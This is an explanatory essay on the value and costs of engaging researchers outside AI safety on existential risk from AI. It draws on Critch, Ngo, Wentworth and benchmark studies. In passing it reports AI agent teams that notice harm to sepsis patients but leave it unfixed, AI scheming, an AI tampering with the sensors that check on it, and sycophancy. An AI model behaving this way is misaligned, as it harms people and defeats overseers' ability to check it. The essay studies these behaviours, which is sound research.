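# Engaging researchers outside AI safety on existential risk: value, costs and evidence

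## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk. Many of them work in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. They disagree about how much attention to give to people outside the field. One camp wants to inform, persuade, fund and work with researchers in fields that have long ignored the issue. Its members think those fields have skills needed to address the problem, and that people there will listen more as the technology becomes more alarming. The other camp fears that such engagement takes up scarce time and makes the priorities it should serve less clear.

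The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, according to *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* by Jehn, Engler and colleagues. Extinction is the clearest case, but the review article *Extinction of the human species* also includes collapses from which humanity never recovers and some more unusual dystopian outcomes. Jehn and colleagues give a long-lasting global dictatorship as an example. Global catastrophic risk is a looser idea, and usually means the risk that a significant fraction of humanity dies or that well-being falls sharply across the world. A cyberattack that cut off electricity to several continents for a month could be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity could not recover. The difference matters for outreach because a security specialist who worries about such a blackout may not worry about extinction.

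An outside researcher is one whose field or daily work is not AI safety. That includes most machine learning researchers, even though they build AI systems, as well as biologists, cryptographers and people who study social media. A cryptographer who expects AI to kill everyone is still an outsider, because the definition depends on what someone works on rather than what they believe. Some cases are unclear, such as a university researcher who spends years making models more reliable without ever using the word "safety".

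AI safety was a very small field when the question arose, at least by its published papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of those accepted at the conferences it surveyed, compared with 318 on AI ethics. By 2025 there were 1,282 safety papers, or 6.4%, slightly more than the 1,213 on ethics. These figures depend heavily on what one counts as safety. *Brainrot* (2026), which uses a looser definition, counts about 600 papers at leading AI venues in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025, and its largest topic is "information hazards", which need not have anything to do with extinction. Jehn and colleagues found that the literature mentioning existential or global catastrophic risk from any source grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. A small group of authors, mostly in the United States and Britain, wrote much of it. Safety research also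 appeared largely at different venues from research on racial harm, one of its nearest neighbours. *Whose Safety?* found only 30 papers focused on race among the 3,307 on safety and ethics at the four machine learning venues that publish most safety research, and very few safety papers at the three venues where research on racial harm is concentrated.

### Alexander's post and Critch's comment

The question came largely out of an argument about how to introduce AI risk to newcomers. On 6 April 2022, in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) criticised how effective altruists were doing this. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and Alexander was writing on its main online forum. The usual introduction started from longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should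 be a key moral priority. Alexander thought this step was unnecessary. A forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that was right, AI with the wrong goals might kill his readers and everyone they knew, and they could care about that without a theory about the distant future.

Alexander supported this with a calculation that counted only people alive today. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost around $30 million to save through highly effective charities. He doubted that longtermists were asking for $30 million for so small a reduction in risk. He therefore argued that longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the present would mostly fund the same things in practice. Leaving out the philosophy would also focus objections on whether the danger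 is really high, which he thought was the question worth arguing about.

William MacAskill, the philosopher best known for defending longtermism, disagreed with *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* in its comment thread. He reported that in message tests on the educated public, the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did noticeably better than "existential risk". Another commenter replied that two of the three best-scoring messages stressed risk anyway. The tests included no message about AI risk and did not single out researchers, so they provide little evidence here. MacAskill also objected that people who learn how powerful AI could be, but don't care much about the distant future, may decide that the benefits to themselves outweigh a small chance of disaster. Getting outsiders' attention could then backfire, because they would want to speed AI up.

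The AI researcher Andrew Critch joined the same thread on Alexander's side. He and David Krueger had already written *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a report on technical research directions that might reduce existential risk. Critch said the title referred explicitly to existential risk, rather than the vaguer "AI safety", because he did not see the danger as so distant that people could postpone dealing with it. Elsewhere on the forum, he argued that existential safety should be a cause that anyone can understand and support without first signing up to effective altruism or longtermism.

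Critch agreed with Alexander up to this point, but he went beyond Alexander's question of how to talk to people and asked which people to talk to. "Ideally, we need to engage as many researchers as possible," Critch wrote. They would think about as many aspects of a functioning civilisation as possible, and work out how AI could get into each of them and become an existential threat. He picked out cybersecurity, internet infrastructure and social media as especially vulnerable. He expected his colleagues to be uneasy, and some to assume that talking to people in cybersecurity or recommender systems (the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees) meant abandoning existential risk as a priority, because those fields had never taken it seriously. Critch answered that powerful AI was making disasters in security and propaganda easy for everybody to imagine, so anyone who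 had written a group off as hopeless should reconsider.

There are two requests here. The ideal is to engage as many researchers as possible. The much more modest conclusion is to re-examine, group by group, who is worth approaching. Someone can accept the modest request and still think that most groups will turn out not to be worth approaching.

Critch had a further reason to care, which shows in a passing remark about "invasive pivotal acts". He had explained the phrase in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, a post of 19 April 2022. Some people concerned with existential risk believed that the first team to build a safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, should use it to shut down every rival project by force. Critch thought they were wrongly assuming that the team would have to do everything itself. He argued that well before that point,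 a company could show surprising capabilities to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders could help to bring in regulation. One commenter objected that the people Critch was criticising had committed no fallacy and were just much more pessimistic about convincing anyone, which the commenter called the biggest crux. If that is right, whether outsiders will listen matters for more than recruitment, because people who think persuasion is hopeless are more likely to favour plans that a small group can carry out alone.

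### Three claims that need different evidence

Critch's comment runs three claims together, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

One claim is that outside fields have something to add. Critch's reason was that AI could do damage through many parts of a civilisation, and the people who know how each part breaks mostly work in other fields. This is plausible if AI would cause a disaster through something like the power grid or the news, but less so if the danger comes from a single system so capable that the security of anyone's network hardly matters. In that case the most useful knowledge is about how such a system comes to have its goals, and a security specialist has less to offer. Good evidence for the claim would be a concrete contribution, such as a method or result that AI safety researchers took from another field and would have struggled to produce themselves.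 Friendly relations with the other field would be weak evidence.

Critch also held that outreach need not displace core work, meaning the work that people concerned with existential risk think reduces it most directly. Read literally, this is easy to defend, because he denied only that talking to security researchers *necessarily* means giving up on existential risk. The serious worry is dilution, a loss of time, clarity or standards in core work as more people and topics come in. Dilution is a matter of degree, and judging it requires knowing where the time and money went and how the field's agenda changed afterwards. Outsiders' opinions can't settle the question, because persuading every recommender-system researcher could still be a net loss for AI safety if its best people spent three years doing it.

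The remaining claim is a forecast that people will become more receptive as technology becomes more frightening. Critch offered no data for it, and his summary was that "as tech gets scarier, we should have some faith". He reasoned that once everyone can picture an AI system carrying out a devastating cyberattack, an existential catastrophe is easier to imagine. But someone who vividly pictures the cyberattack may conclude only that the world needs better defences against cyberattacks. A proper test would compare the same people, or at least similar ones, before and after the technology changed. It would also have to separate the effect of alarm from the effects of other factors that changed over the same years, such as funding for safety research.

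The COVID-19 pandemic offers a rough precedent. Jehn and colleagues found that the literature on global catastrophes shrank in 2020, although scientific output as a whole did not. Papers on pandemics increased, while output on every other topic fell or stayed level. Jehn and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers switched from their existing work to the pandemic. If so, a frightening event changed what people worked on within months. This mildly supports Critch's forecast, though these researchers already studied catastrophes and so were among the easiest to influence. It also counts somewhat against the claim about displacement, since the other topics seem to have lost the time that pandemics gained.

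### Three grades of receptivity

A researcher can be "receptive" in at least three senses. The weakest is being willing to listen, such as by attending the talk, reading the paper or taking the meeting. A stronger sense is agreeing that existential risk from AI matters. The strongest is changing their work because of it.

Success at one grade of engagement is weak evidence of success at the next, because each requires something different. Listening takes an hour. Agreeing takes very little, at least on an anonymous survey. Changing one's work can mean losing a grant, a couple of years of publications and a supervisor's goodwill, and it also requires a project to change to. In a made-up example, 100 security researchers come to a talk, 60 leave agreeing that the risk matters, and 3 go on to work on it. An organiser with a questionnaire would report 60% agreement and could call the talk a success,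 while someone who wanted more research might be disappointed with the 3, a result the questionnaire could not have predicted.

A comment under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* describes people who fall between the grades. The commenter had been telling software engineers about PaLM and DALL-E, AI systems that respectively produce text and images. Many of them, the commenter reported, now instinctively saw the technology as dangerous and had started to think about safety. They had no plan, but they now thought that having one was important. This is one person's impression, and it describes engineers who agreed but did not change their work. Another reader asked whether the commenter had tried to convince these same engineers before. This matters because, if they first heard the argument that year, they might have agreed with it even before the new systems appeared, in which case the systems did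 not change their minds.

Jehn and colleagues similarly found that many fields have taken up the idea of existential or global catastrophic risk in published research, but often only as a point for discussion. Their database search picked up any document that used either term, so a passing mention could count as much as a decade of work until someone read the paper. Growth in the number of these documents may mean only that more people have heard of the idea.

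People don't always reach the grades in order. A security engineer can take a well-paid job protecting an AI company's models from theft and still think that talk of extinction is silly. That may not matter to someone who only wants the models protected, although an engineer who came for the salary may leave for a better one. Researchers can also fake the highest grade, sometimes without meaning to, by describing an existing project as safety work and continuing it unchanged. A list of paper titles would not reveal this, because telling whether someone's work has changed requires knowing what they were doing before.

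## What could researchers in other fields contribute?

Outside researchers could help reduce existential risk in four main ways. They might have skills that AI safety lacks, or understand the common failures of systems that AI could damage. They might already have published answers that safety researchers would otherwise spend a long time looking for. They also review papers, teach students, award grants and advise governments, so their opinions can matter even if they don't change their research topic.

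### Skills, knowledge and influence

In OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that alignment research needed skills most safety researchers lacked. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. Alignment methods often learn from human judgements, so they can go wrong when people are biased, emotional or confused. Irving and Askell wanted to test this with careful experiments on people. Most safety researchers knew machine learning, which the pair did not consider "sufficient background to carry out these experiments" (quoted in VentureBeat).

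Irving has since returned to the subject with colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. People's judgements are biased and change with context, their values conflict, and their attention is limited. People also struggle to work out what would have happened otherwise and to check work that exceeds their expertise. Voudouris and colleagues call these judgements "strikingly under-examined", which suggests the 2019 appeal had only a modest effect.

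Critch wanted to talk to security and social media researchers because they know about vulnerable systems. Other fields also know how institutions cope with disasters. Barnes (2017), in *What can x-risk learn from established fields?*, reported on a Cambridge conference where one speaker described reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers. Reinsurers adopted statistical models of catastrophes in the 1990s. Their prices did not change after the very expensive disasters of 2011, because the losses fell within the range the models predicted. Prices did change quickly after a new estimate of how fast hurricanes weaken over the US coast. Someone who wants to make AI companies insure against disasters could learn from this, although there is no record of past AI catastrophes to build models from, as there is for hurricanes.

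Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, think AI safety researchers waste time by ignoring existing literature. They say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, keep reinventing existing methods. The article also describes critics' concerns about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They fear that a small, close-knit group will read too much into odd behaviour, as researchers who taught language to apes did 50 years ago. People who feel ignored have an interest in saying that newcomers should cite them more, but both complaints are specific enough to check.

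Influence is harder to measure, but computer science has a suggestive case. In 2018 Brent Hecht and others proposed that peer reviewers should make authors discuss the possible harms of their work as well as the benefits. By 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to submit statements about broader impacts. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch credited this proposal and similar efforts for the change. He thought extinction would be easier to discuss once researchers were used to discussing bad outcomes at all. Authors could write these statements without changing their topic or their minds, so the rule is better evidence of reviewers' power than of any reduction in risk.

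### ARCHES and its 29 directions

In their 2020 report, known as ARCHES, Critch and Krueger took 29 directions in AI research and asked how each might help humanity survive. They gave each direction a motivating scenario, existing work to build on and a discussion of possible side effects. They did not exclude directions that might do harm, because that would have left "a very empty document". They also did not exclude work that people would probably do for unrelated reasons.

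Critch and Krueger use the term "prepotent" for AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse. They don't assume that such AI must outthink humans at everything. It might do science better than all the world's experts together, but it might also copy itself too fast for anyone to respond, or manipulate nations into giving up control. They compare AI that copies itself to a virus, which can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself. On this view, people who study epidemics or propaganda may know something relevant even if they know little about machine intelligence.

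Critch and Krueger sorted the research directions by the number of people and AI systems involved. Twelve concern one person using one system, eight concern one person using several, and nine involve several people or institutions with a stake in what the AI does. They divided each group into work on understanding, instructing and controlling AI systems. They expected that once one person could hand a task to one AI system, many others would soon do the same, and the systems would affect each other. Some directions are close to psychology and economics, such as modeling human cognition and how people make decisions with limited time and information.

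The report is less useful for persuading sceptics, because Critch and Krueger wrote it mainly for AI researchers who already have some interest in existential safety and did not try to show that catastrophe is likely. They also did not rank the research directions, so a reader could not tell from the report which to work on first.

### Rating ten research areas

In November 2020, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scored ten existing research areas on helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness measures how much new contributions to an area would probably help existential safety, including when other people use them for other purposes. Educational value measures how much someone worried about existential risk would learn by studying the area. Neglect compares the area's technical progress so far with the progress Critch thought necessary,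 so a popular area can still be neglected.

These are four of the ten, with scores out of 10:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

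Out-of-distribution robustness means making AI work in conditions that differ from its training. Critch gave it 1 for helpfulness, even though it sounds like safety work, because he expected companies to use progress mostly to release more products sooner. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to fund the research themselves.

Agent foundations is the theory of what it means to make decisions and pursue goals. Critch thought people could misuse its results, but he gave it the highest educational score of any area because its researchers question assumptions that others in AI safety take for granted. In one of his examples, AI systems perform a million operations, any of which could cause extinction. To be just 55% confident that all of them are safe, one needs to be about 99.99994% confident that each one is safe.

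Computational social choice uses algorithms to turn many people's preferences into group decisions. Critch expected that once AI systems reliably served their individual users, they would be too numerous and too fast for people to keep track of, so other algorithms would have to hold them to account. In his view, researchers in this field had thought hardest about how to do that.

Accountability research looks for ways to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do. Critch compared AI companies with drug companies, which need certification to make synthetic viruses, must follow standard safety procedures and face outside audits. In 2020, AI companies could experiment with dangerous systems in private without comparable rules. He scored the area low on educational value only because it had produced little technical work to learn from.

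Critch called the scores entirely subjective, and they drew substantial disagreement. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in the comments that companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, so better robustness methods would make the systems they release more reliable. Critch replied that reliability is the main factor in deciding when to release, so better methods mostly lead companies to release sooner. Christiano also disputed Critch's claim that alignment research is generally unhelpful to existential safety. He argued that AI systems are less likely to do something terrible that nobody wanted if developers can control what the systems are trying to do.

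The ratings depend largely on where one thinks the danger lies. Critch attributed the largest share of his estimated risk to problems other than individual systems with the wrong goals. Someone who mainly fears a single such system could reasonably reverse the order of parts of the table. Christiano agreed that society's institutions need improvement before powerful AI arrives, but still doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve them. If he is right, the ratings may understate the case for engaging lawyers and political scientists, because all ten areas belong to AI research or nearby parts of computer science.

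### Making a demand reasonable

Critch mainly hoped that technical research would help society regulate AI. He used "governance demand" to mean social or political pressure on AI developers to produce or avoid some large-scale effect, such as pressure to make AI fair or to keep it from causing extinction. Researchers would anticipate a demand that might arise in the next 10 to 30 years, then develop and publish ways to meet it. Published solutions would make the demand legitimate, in the sense that people could see it was achievable. When the pressure arrived, companies could adopt the solutions and governments could require them.

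For instance, a legislature might want outside inspectors to be able to establish why an AI system made a decision. A company can reply that nobody knows how to build such a system. Legislators may well accept this if the necessary method is ten years of research away, but the argument is harder to make if the method has already been published. Critch warned against exaggerating how complete a solution is, even to help pass a law. He saw research on fairness and interpretability as answering demands that already existed, and social choice research as preparing for a future one.

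Outside researchers can help through this route because many of them know which demands are technically realistic in their own area. It works best where feasibility is the main obstacle to regulation, since a conference paper won't give a government the will to regulate.

The AI researcher Daniel Filan raised a different problem, that some demands are bad. Established companies can capture a regulator and use the rules to keep competitors out, and people who don't understand an activity may restrict it for no good reason. Filan wanted researchers to help only with demands that are in fact legitimate. Critch, who had praised the European Union's data protection law despite its flaws, replied that the law was valuable because it started a process that gives governments a say in what companies may build. That is a fair defence of an imperfect first law, but researchers still have to judge which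 demands deserve their help, and expertise in algorithms does not make them good at that.

### Which contributions need belief in existential risk?

Researchers can do quite a lot of useful work without believing in existential risk. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch suggested reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, while pretending that existential risk is ridiculous. He said it still makes perfect sense as a paper about accidents such as robots knocking over vases. ARCHES doesn't make sense when read that way, because it keeps returning to extinction. In the essay, Critch also gave fairness research 6 for helpfulness, while acknowledging that most people in the area did not have existential safety in mind.

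This weakens the case for engagement somewhat. Outreach deserves no credit for work that fairness researchers would have done anyway. The same goes for interpretability, which Critch expected companies to fund because it would speed up their development. He forecast that its neglect score would drop from 6 in 2020 to 2 in 2030. Engagement is justified only by work that would otherwise have happened too late or not at all.

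Belief in existential risk probably matters most when researchers decide what to do with a method they already have. Critch and Krueger note that a safety technique can work on current systems but fail on more powerful ones, leaving people with false confidence. Someone who only wants this year's product to work has little reason to check for that. But the researcher with the skill doesn't have to be the one who is worried. A safety team can hire a psychologist to measure how often people miss an AI system's mistakes, and the psychologist can do excellent work without any opinion about extinction.

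That arrangement depends on safety teams wanting the psychologist. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, once wrote about conversations with academics on AI safety, and an academic who mostly works with behavioural and biological scientists replied. The commenter reported that the brighter of these scientists are often excited to hear that AI should be aligned with human values, since many of them study human values. When they ask whether people in AI safety would respect their expertise and want to collaborate, the commenter has to tell them "Probably not", because the field expects technical knowledge of machine learning first.

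The comment predicts how insiders would behave but gives no example of an offer they turned down. *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, by a computational cognitive scientist, gives more detail. The writer estimated that the field had between zero and two openings a year for people who run experiments on humans in collaboration with machine learning researchers. One applicant for such a job at DeepMind reported being asked in the early stages about neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not about research on human subjects. This didn't surprise the writer, who thought that people had misread Irving and Askell's title. In the writer's view, AI safety needed a few unusually quantitative cognitive scientists, and an economist who had never programmed would not find a job there.

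So AI safety may lack both behavioural science skills and jobs for people who have them. The hiring figures are one person's estimate and could be out of date, and Voudouris and colleagues show that at least some insiders value the expertise. Still, anyone who recruits behavioural scientists because of the 2019 argument should have work for them.

### An old idea about bystanders, tested on AI

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) uses an idea from social psychology, diffusion of responsibility, to explain why a team of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. Social psychologists have known since the 1960s that people may fail to act in an emergency when others are present, partly because each feels less responsible. Sociologists have studied related failures in organisations, including the one behind the loss of the space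 shuttle *Challenger*.

In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, so the experiment measured which goal they sacrificed. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and treating only the 27 needed to reach the 95% target would bring the average cost to $1,445.

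Each team had one manager and eight coders, who were each given part of the program to write. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's program, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the two weakest.

Srinivasan and colleagues reasoned that agents could fail to take responsibility at two stages. Perhaps none would test the finished program, because each had only its own part to do, or one would see that the program misses sick patients and leave the problem to someone else. The researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent in each run tested the whole program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it.

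They then used a regression to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 percentage points higher than a team. Controlling for testing reduced the gap to 18 points, and adding discovery reduced it to 17. Adding attempts at a fix left only 4 points, so the three behaviours together accounted for 84% of the gap. Most of the reduction came at the last step, which suggests that the larger problem was agents who noticed the harm but did not try to fix it.

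This analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, but the attempted remedies test this more directly. Giving the agents a group chat or having them review each other's work did not reliably help. Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, raised the team's score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points, and only this combination reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. The specification seems to have worked by making agents more cautious, since it had little effect on how often they tested the program or discovered harm.

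The explanation held up less well in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. Diffusion of responsibility appeared there too, but it consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

Even so, Srinivasan and colleagues used an idea from outside computer science to decide what to look for and to choose a remedy, which worked. Critch's case needs concrete contributions like this, and the result supports the concern in ARCHES that systems which behave well alone may not behave well together. It is much weaker evidence for outreach, because the studies of bystanders and of *Challenger* were already published, and nobody had to convince the researchers who wrote them that AI might cause human extinction.

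## How could outreach weaken work on core priorities?

AI safety researchers can borrow a published idea with very little effort, but engaging the people who have such ideas takes specialists' time and can change what the field works on. People who fear that outreach will dilute the field have described several ways this could happen, some with much better evidence than others.

### Specialists' time

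*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Richard Ngo, 2026) gives a fairly detailed account of time lost to explaining alignment ideas to mainstream machine learning researchers. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, thinks the two groups had different basic concepts. Machine learning researchers took a system's goal to be whatever its designers wrote into its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. Alignment researchers wanted to discuss systems that learn some other goal, or that understand their own situation, and neither idea fitted the mainstream concepts. Ngo recalls that translating between the two was laborious and unrewarding. He says outsiders raised objections that seemed nitpicky, and those who accepted a concept in principle rarely followed it through, partly because of what it would have meant for their careers.

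Translating safety ideas for outsiders could also confuse the researchers who do it. Ngo's example is "goal misgeneralization", a term for a system that keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The term implies that the system missed a correct way to generalise from its training. Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that "correct" has no clear meaning here. He now puts much less value on a paper he wrote largely to explain alignment in machine learning terms. He also thinks Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest philanthropic funder, made a significant mistake by pushing for this kind of engagement.

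Ngo does report some benefits. Machine learning researchers made their alignment colleagues more precise and pointed them to existing literature. After Ajeya Cotra gave a talk at OpenAI about AI systems' awareness of their situation, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, began to take the idea seriously. Ngo believes this was a main reason Sutskever moved into alignment research. A talk with that result could make up for many wasted conversations, although Ngo thought Sutskever's later research stayed too close to machine learning's concepts to be promising. Ngo's account is good evidence that outreach took time from core work, but he is judging from memory and gives no count of hours, so it is a poor guide to how much.

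### Ideas that change as they spread

The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of that movement's main organisations, grew wary of mass media because its ideas lost too much detail there. Kerry Vaughan explained this reasoning in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), where fidelity means how much of an idea's detail survives when it passes from one person to another. Vaughan's main example was earning to give, the idea that some people do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. Newspaper headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." left out most of the argument, which filled a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis and depends on matters such as who would otherwise have taken the job.

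Vaughan judged ways of spreading ideas by how many ideas they can cover, how deeply they cover them, how much feedback they allow and whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. A political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long conversation does well.

A poor introduction can also be hard to undo. Vaughan drew on *How valuable is movement growth?*, in which Owen Cotton-Barratt models how much people know about a movement and how much they like it. Publicity that raises awareness without raising goodwill can win some supporters now but reduce the number who might ever join.

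Vaughan also considered whether ideas drift towards what most people already think. "High-impact cause" might come to mean any cause with some evidence behind it and a plausible course of action, which would cover many charities. "Existential safety" could similarly come to mean reliable software. Vaughan was unsure whether such drift was a serious worry.

For outreach to researchers, the model mostly helps in choosing a method. Seminars and long conversations, both common ways to approach scientists, preserve ideas far better than newspaper articles do. They also take the most specialist time per person reached, so conveying the ideas accurately leaves specialists less time for core priorities. Some misunderstandings don't matter much, since outsiders can do useful work without accepting the whole case for it.

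### Relabelled research

Hobbhahn found that many academics who asked how they could help were more interested in making their topic sound like AI safety than in changing it, and he admitted to having done something similar himself. Researchers have an incentive to do this because rewriting an introduction takes much less time than changing topics.

Relabelling of this kind can take grants and reviewers' attention from core work and make a neglected problem look well staffed. How much core work loses depends partly on who funds the relabelled research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) counts safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers without such links.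 If some of them relabelled their work, they probably took little of the safety funders' money.

The count can't show how many researchers did this, because an AI model classified papers as safety work based on their titles and abstracts, which are the parts a researcher would rewrite.

### Newcomers and easier problems

Alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that newcomers can sincerely change their work and still choose the wrong problems. He compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Most researchers, he says, work on easy problems rather than those that might decide whether humanity survives.

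He explains this partly through selection. Suppose two new graduates get short grants. Alice studies how to make an AI system reveal what it knows, realises after a few months that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue so that a person can judge their claims. He produces some toy results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether he has made extinction less likely. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems.

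Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, using the example of another newcomer, Carol, who notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders what to do without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. She justifies the choice afterwards, and if someone argues her out of that justification, she finds another.

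He mainly blames the effective altruist student clubs that supplied many recruits. He thinks progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, which typical science undergraduates lack. He would like to recruit physicists and have them form a mostly separate community, so he still favors engaging some outside researchers.

Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers are looking in the wrong place, and argues for this in other posts. Someone who thinks debate is promising has no reason to accept that Bob wasted his time. A critic replied in a later review on the same page that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible attention to problems people can solve. The critic also said Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Another reviewer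 found the account of flinching insightful, but thought people could do great work by following their curiosity.

These objections weaken the selection argument less than the psychological one, because the selection argument depends only on funders rewarding visible output. It would also apply to physicists, since a physicist with nothing to show after six months would be as likely as Alice to lose the grant.

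Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, made the opposite case in the Alignment Newsletter. He argued that making AI systems safe takes many small improvements, more than a few researchers "with the purest intentions" could produce. He wanted the field to stop sneering at people whose work helps with both present and long-term safety. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives a rough guess that the work on alignment is 10% to 20% done and not on track to finish in time. If that is right, rejecting imperfect help could do more harm than accepting it. But thousands of small improvements to other things may add very little if, as Wentworth argues, one hard problem decides the outcome.

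### Safety research that mainly improves capabilities

A newcomer's work can also make AI more powerful without making it much safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting such work as safety research. The paper tests whether common safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, mostly measure general ability.

Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues converted 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it to give each model a capabilities score. They ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation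 of 100% would mean that the two rankings were the same, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
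| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment by age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capabilities tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A company could improve its results on ETHICS or TruthfulQA by training a bigger model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. This would not work for sycophancy, which got worse as models improved. Ren and colleagues could not reliably predict which benchmarks would correlate with capabilities, so they recommend that designers of new benchmarks report the correlation.

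Research can still be useful when the correlation is high. The Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, correlates with accuracy at 95.5% across the language models, but researchers can use it to check whether a technique makes a single model's confidence more realistic. Researchers also used QuALITY in experiments on how people might supervise AI that knows more than they do, where a higher raw score was not necessarily the aim. Ren and colleagues think many methods from that research are really capability improvements, but the correlation alone does not establish this.

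Outsiders did not cause most of this problem. Ren and colleagues note that this research on supervision was popular among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but attracted little interest elsewhere. The main benchmarks for bias, a topic more closely associated with AI ethics, correlated only weakly with capabilities.

Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) gives an example of insiders doing the same thing. Alignment researchers at OpenAI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The company found that its raters preferred the answers of one model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method in ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano, who worked on the method, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if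 OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good dialogue. He also thinks that holding the method back would have led to more abrupt progress later. Ngo finds these arguments suspect. Either way, the researchers were already committed to alignment, so keeping outsiders away would not have stopped them.

A commenter on Ngo's earlier *What just happened?* post offered the simpler explanation that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. The commenter added that telling more people how important powerful AI could be will inevitably lead some of them to race to build it. This is a real drawback of outreach, and MacAskill had worried about something similar in 2022. The drawback was probably larger before ChatGPT, when an outreach talk might have been what first led a researcher to take the technology seriously.

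### Did growth change the field's work?

As AI safety has grown, technical work has become a smaller share of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 300 people worked full time on technical safety in 2022, and 100 on non-technical work such as policy. By 2025 the figures were about 600 and 500. Technical work fell from 75% of the total to 55%, but the number of people doing it doubled. This counts as dilution only if what matters is the field's average focus, rather than the total labour going into technical research.

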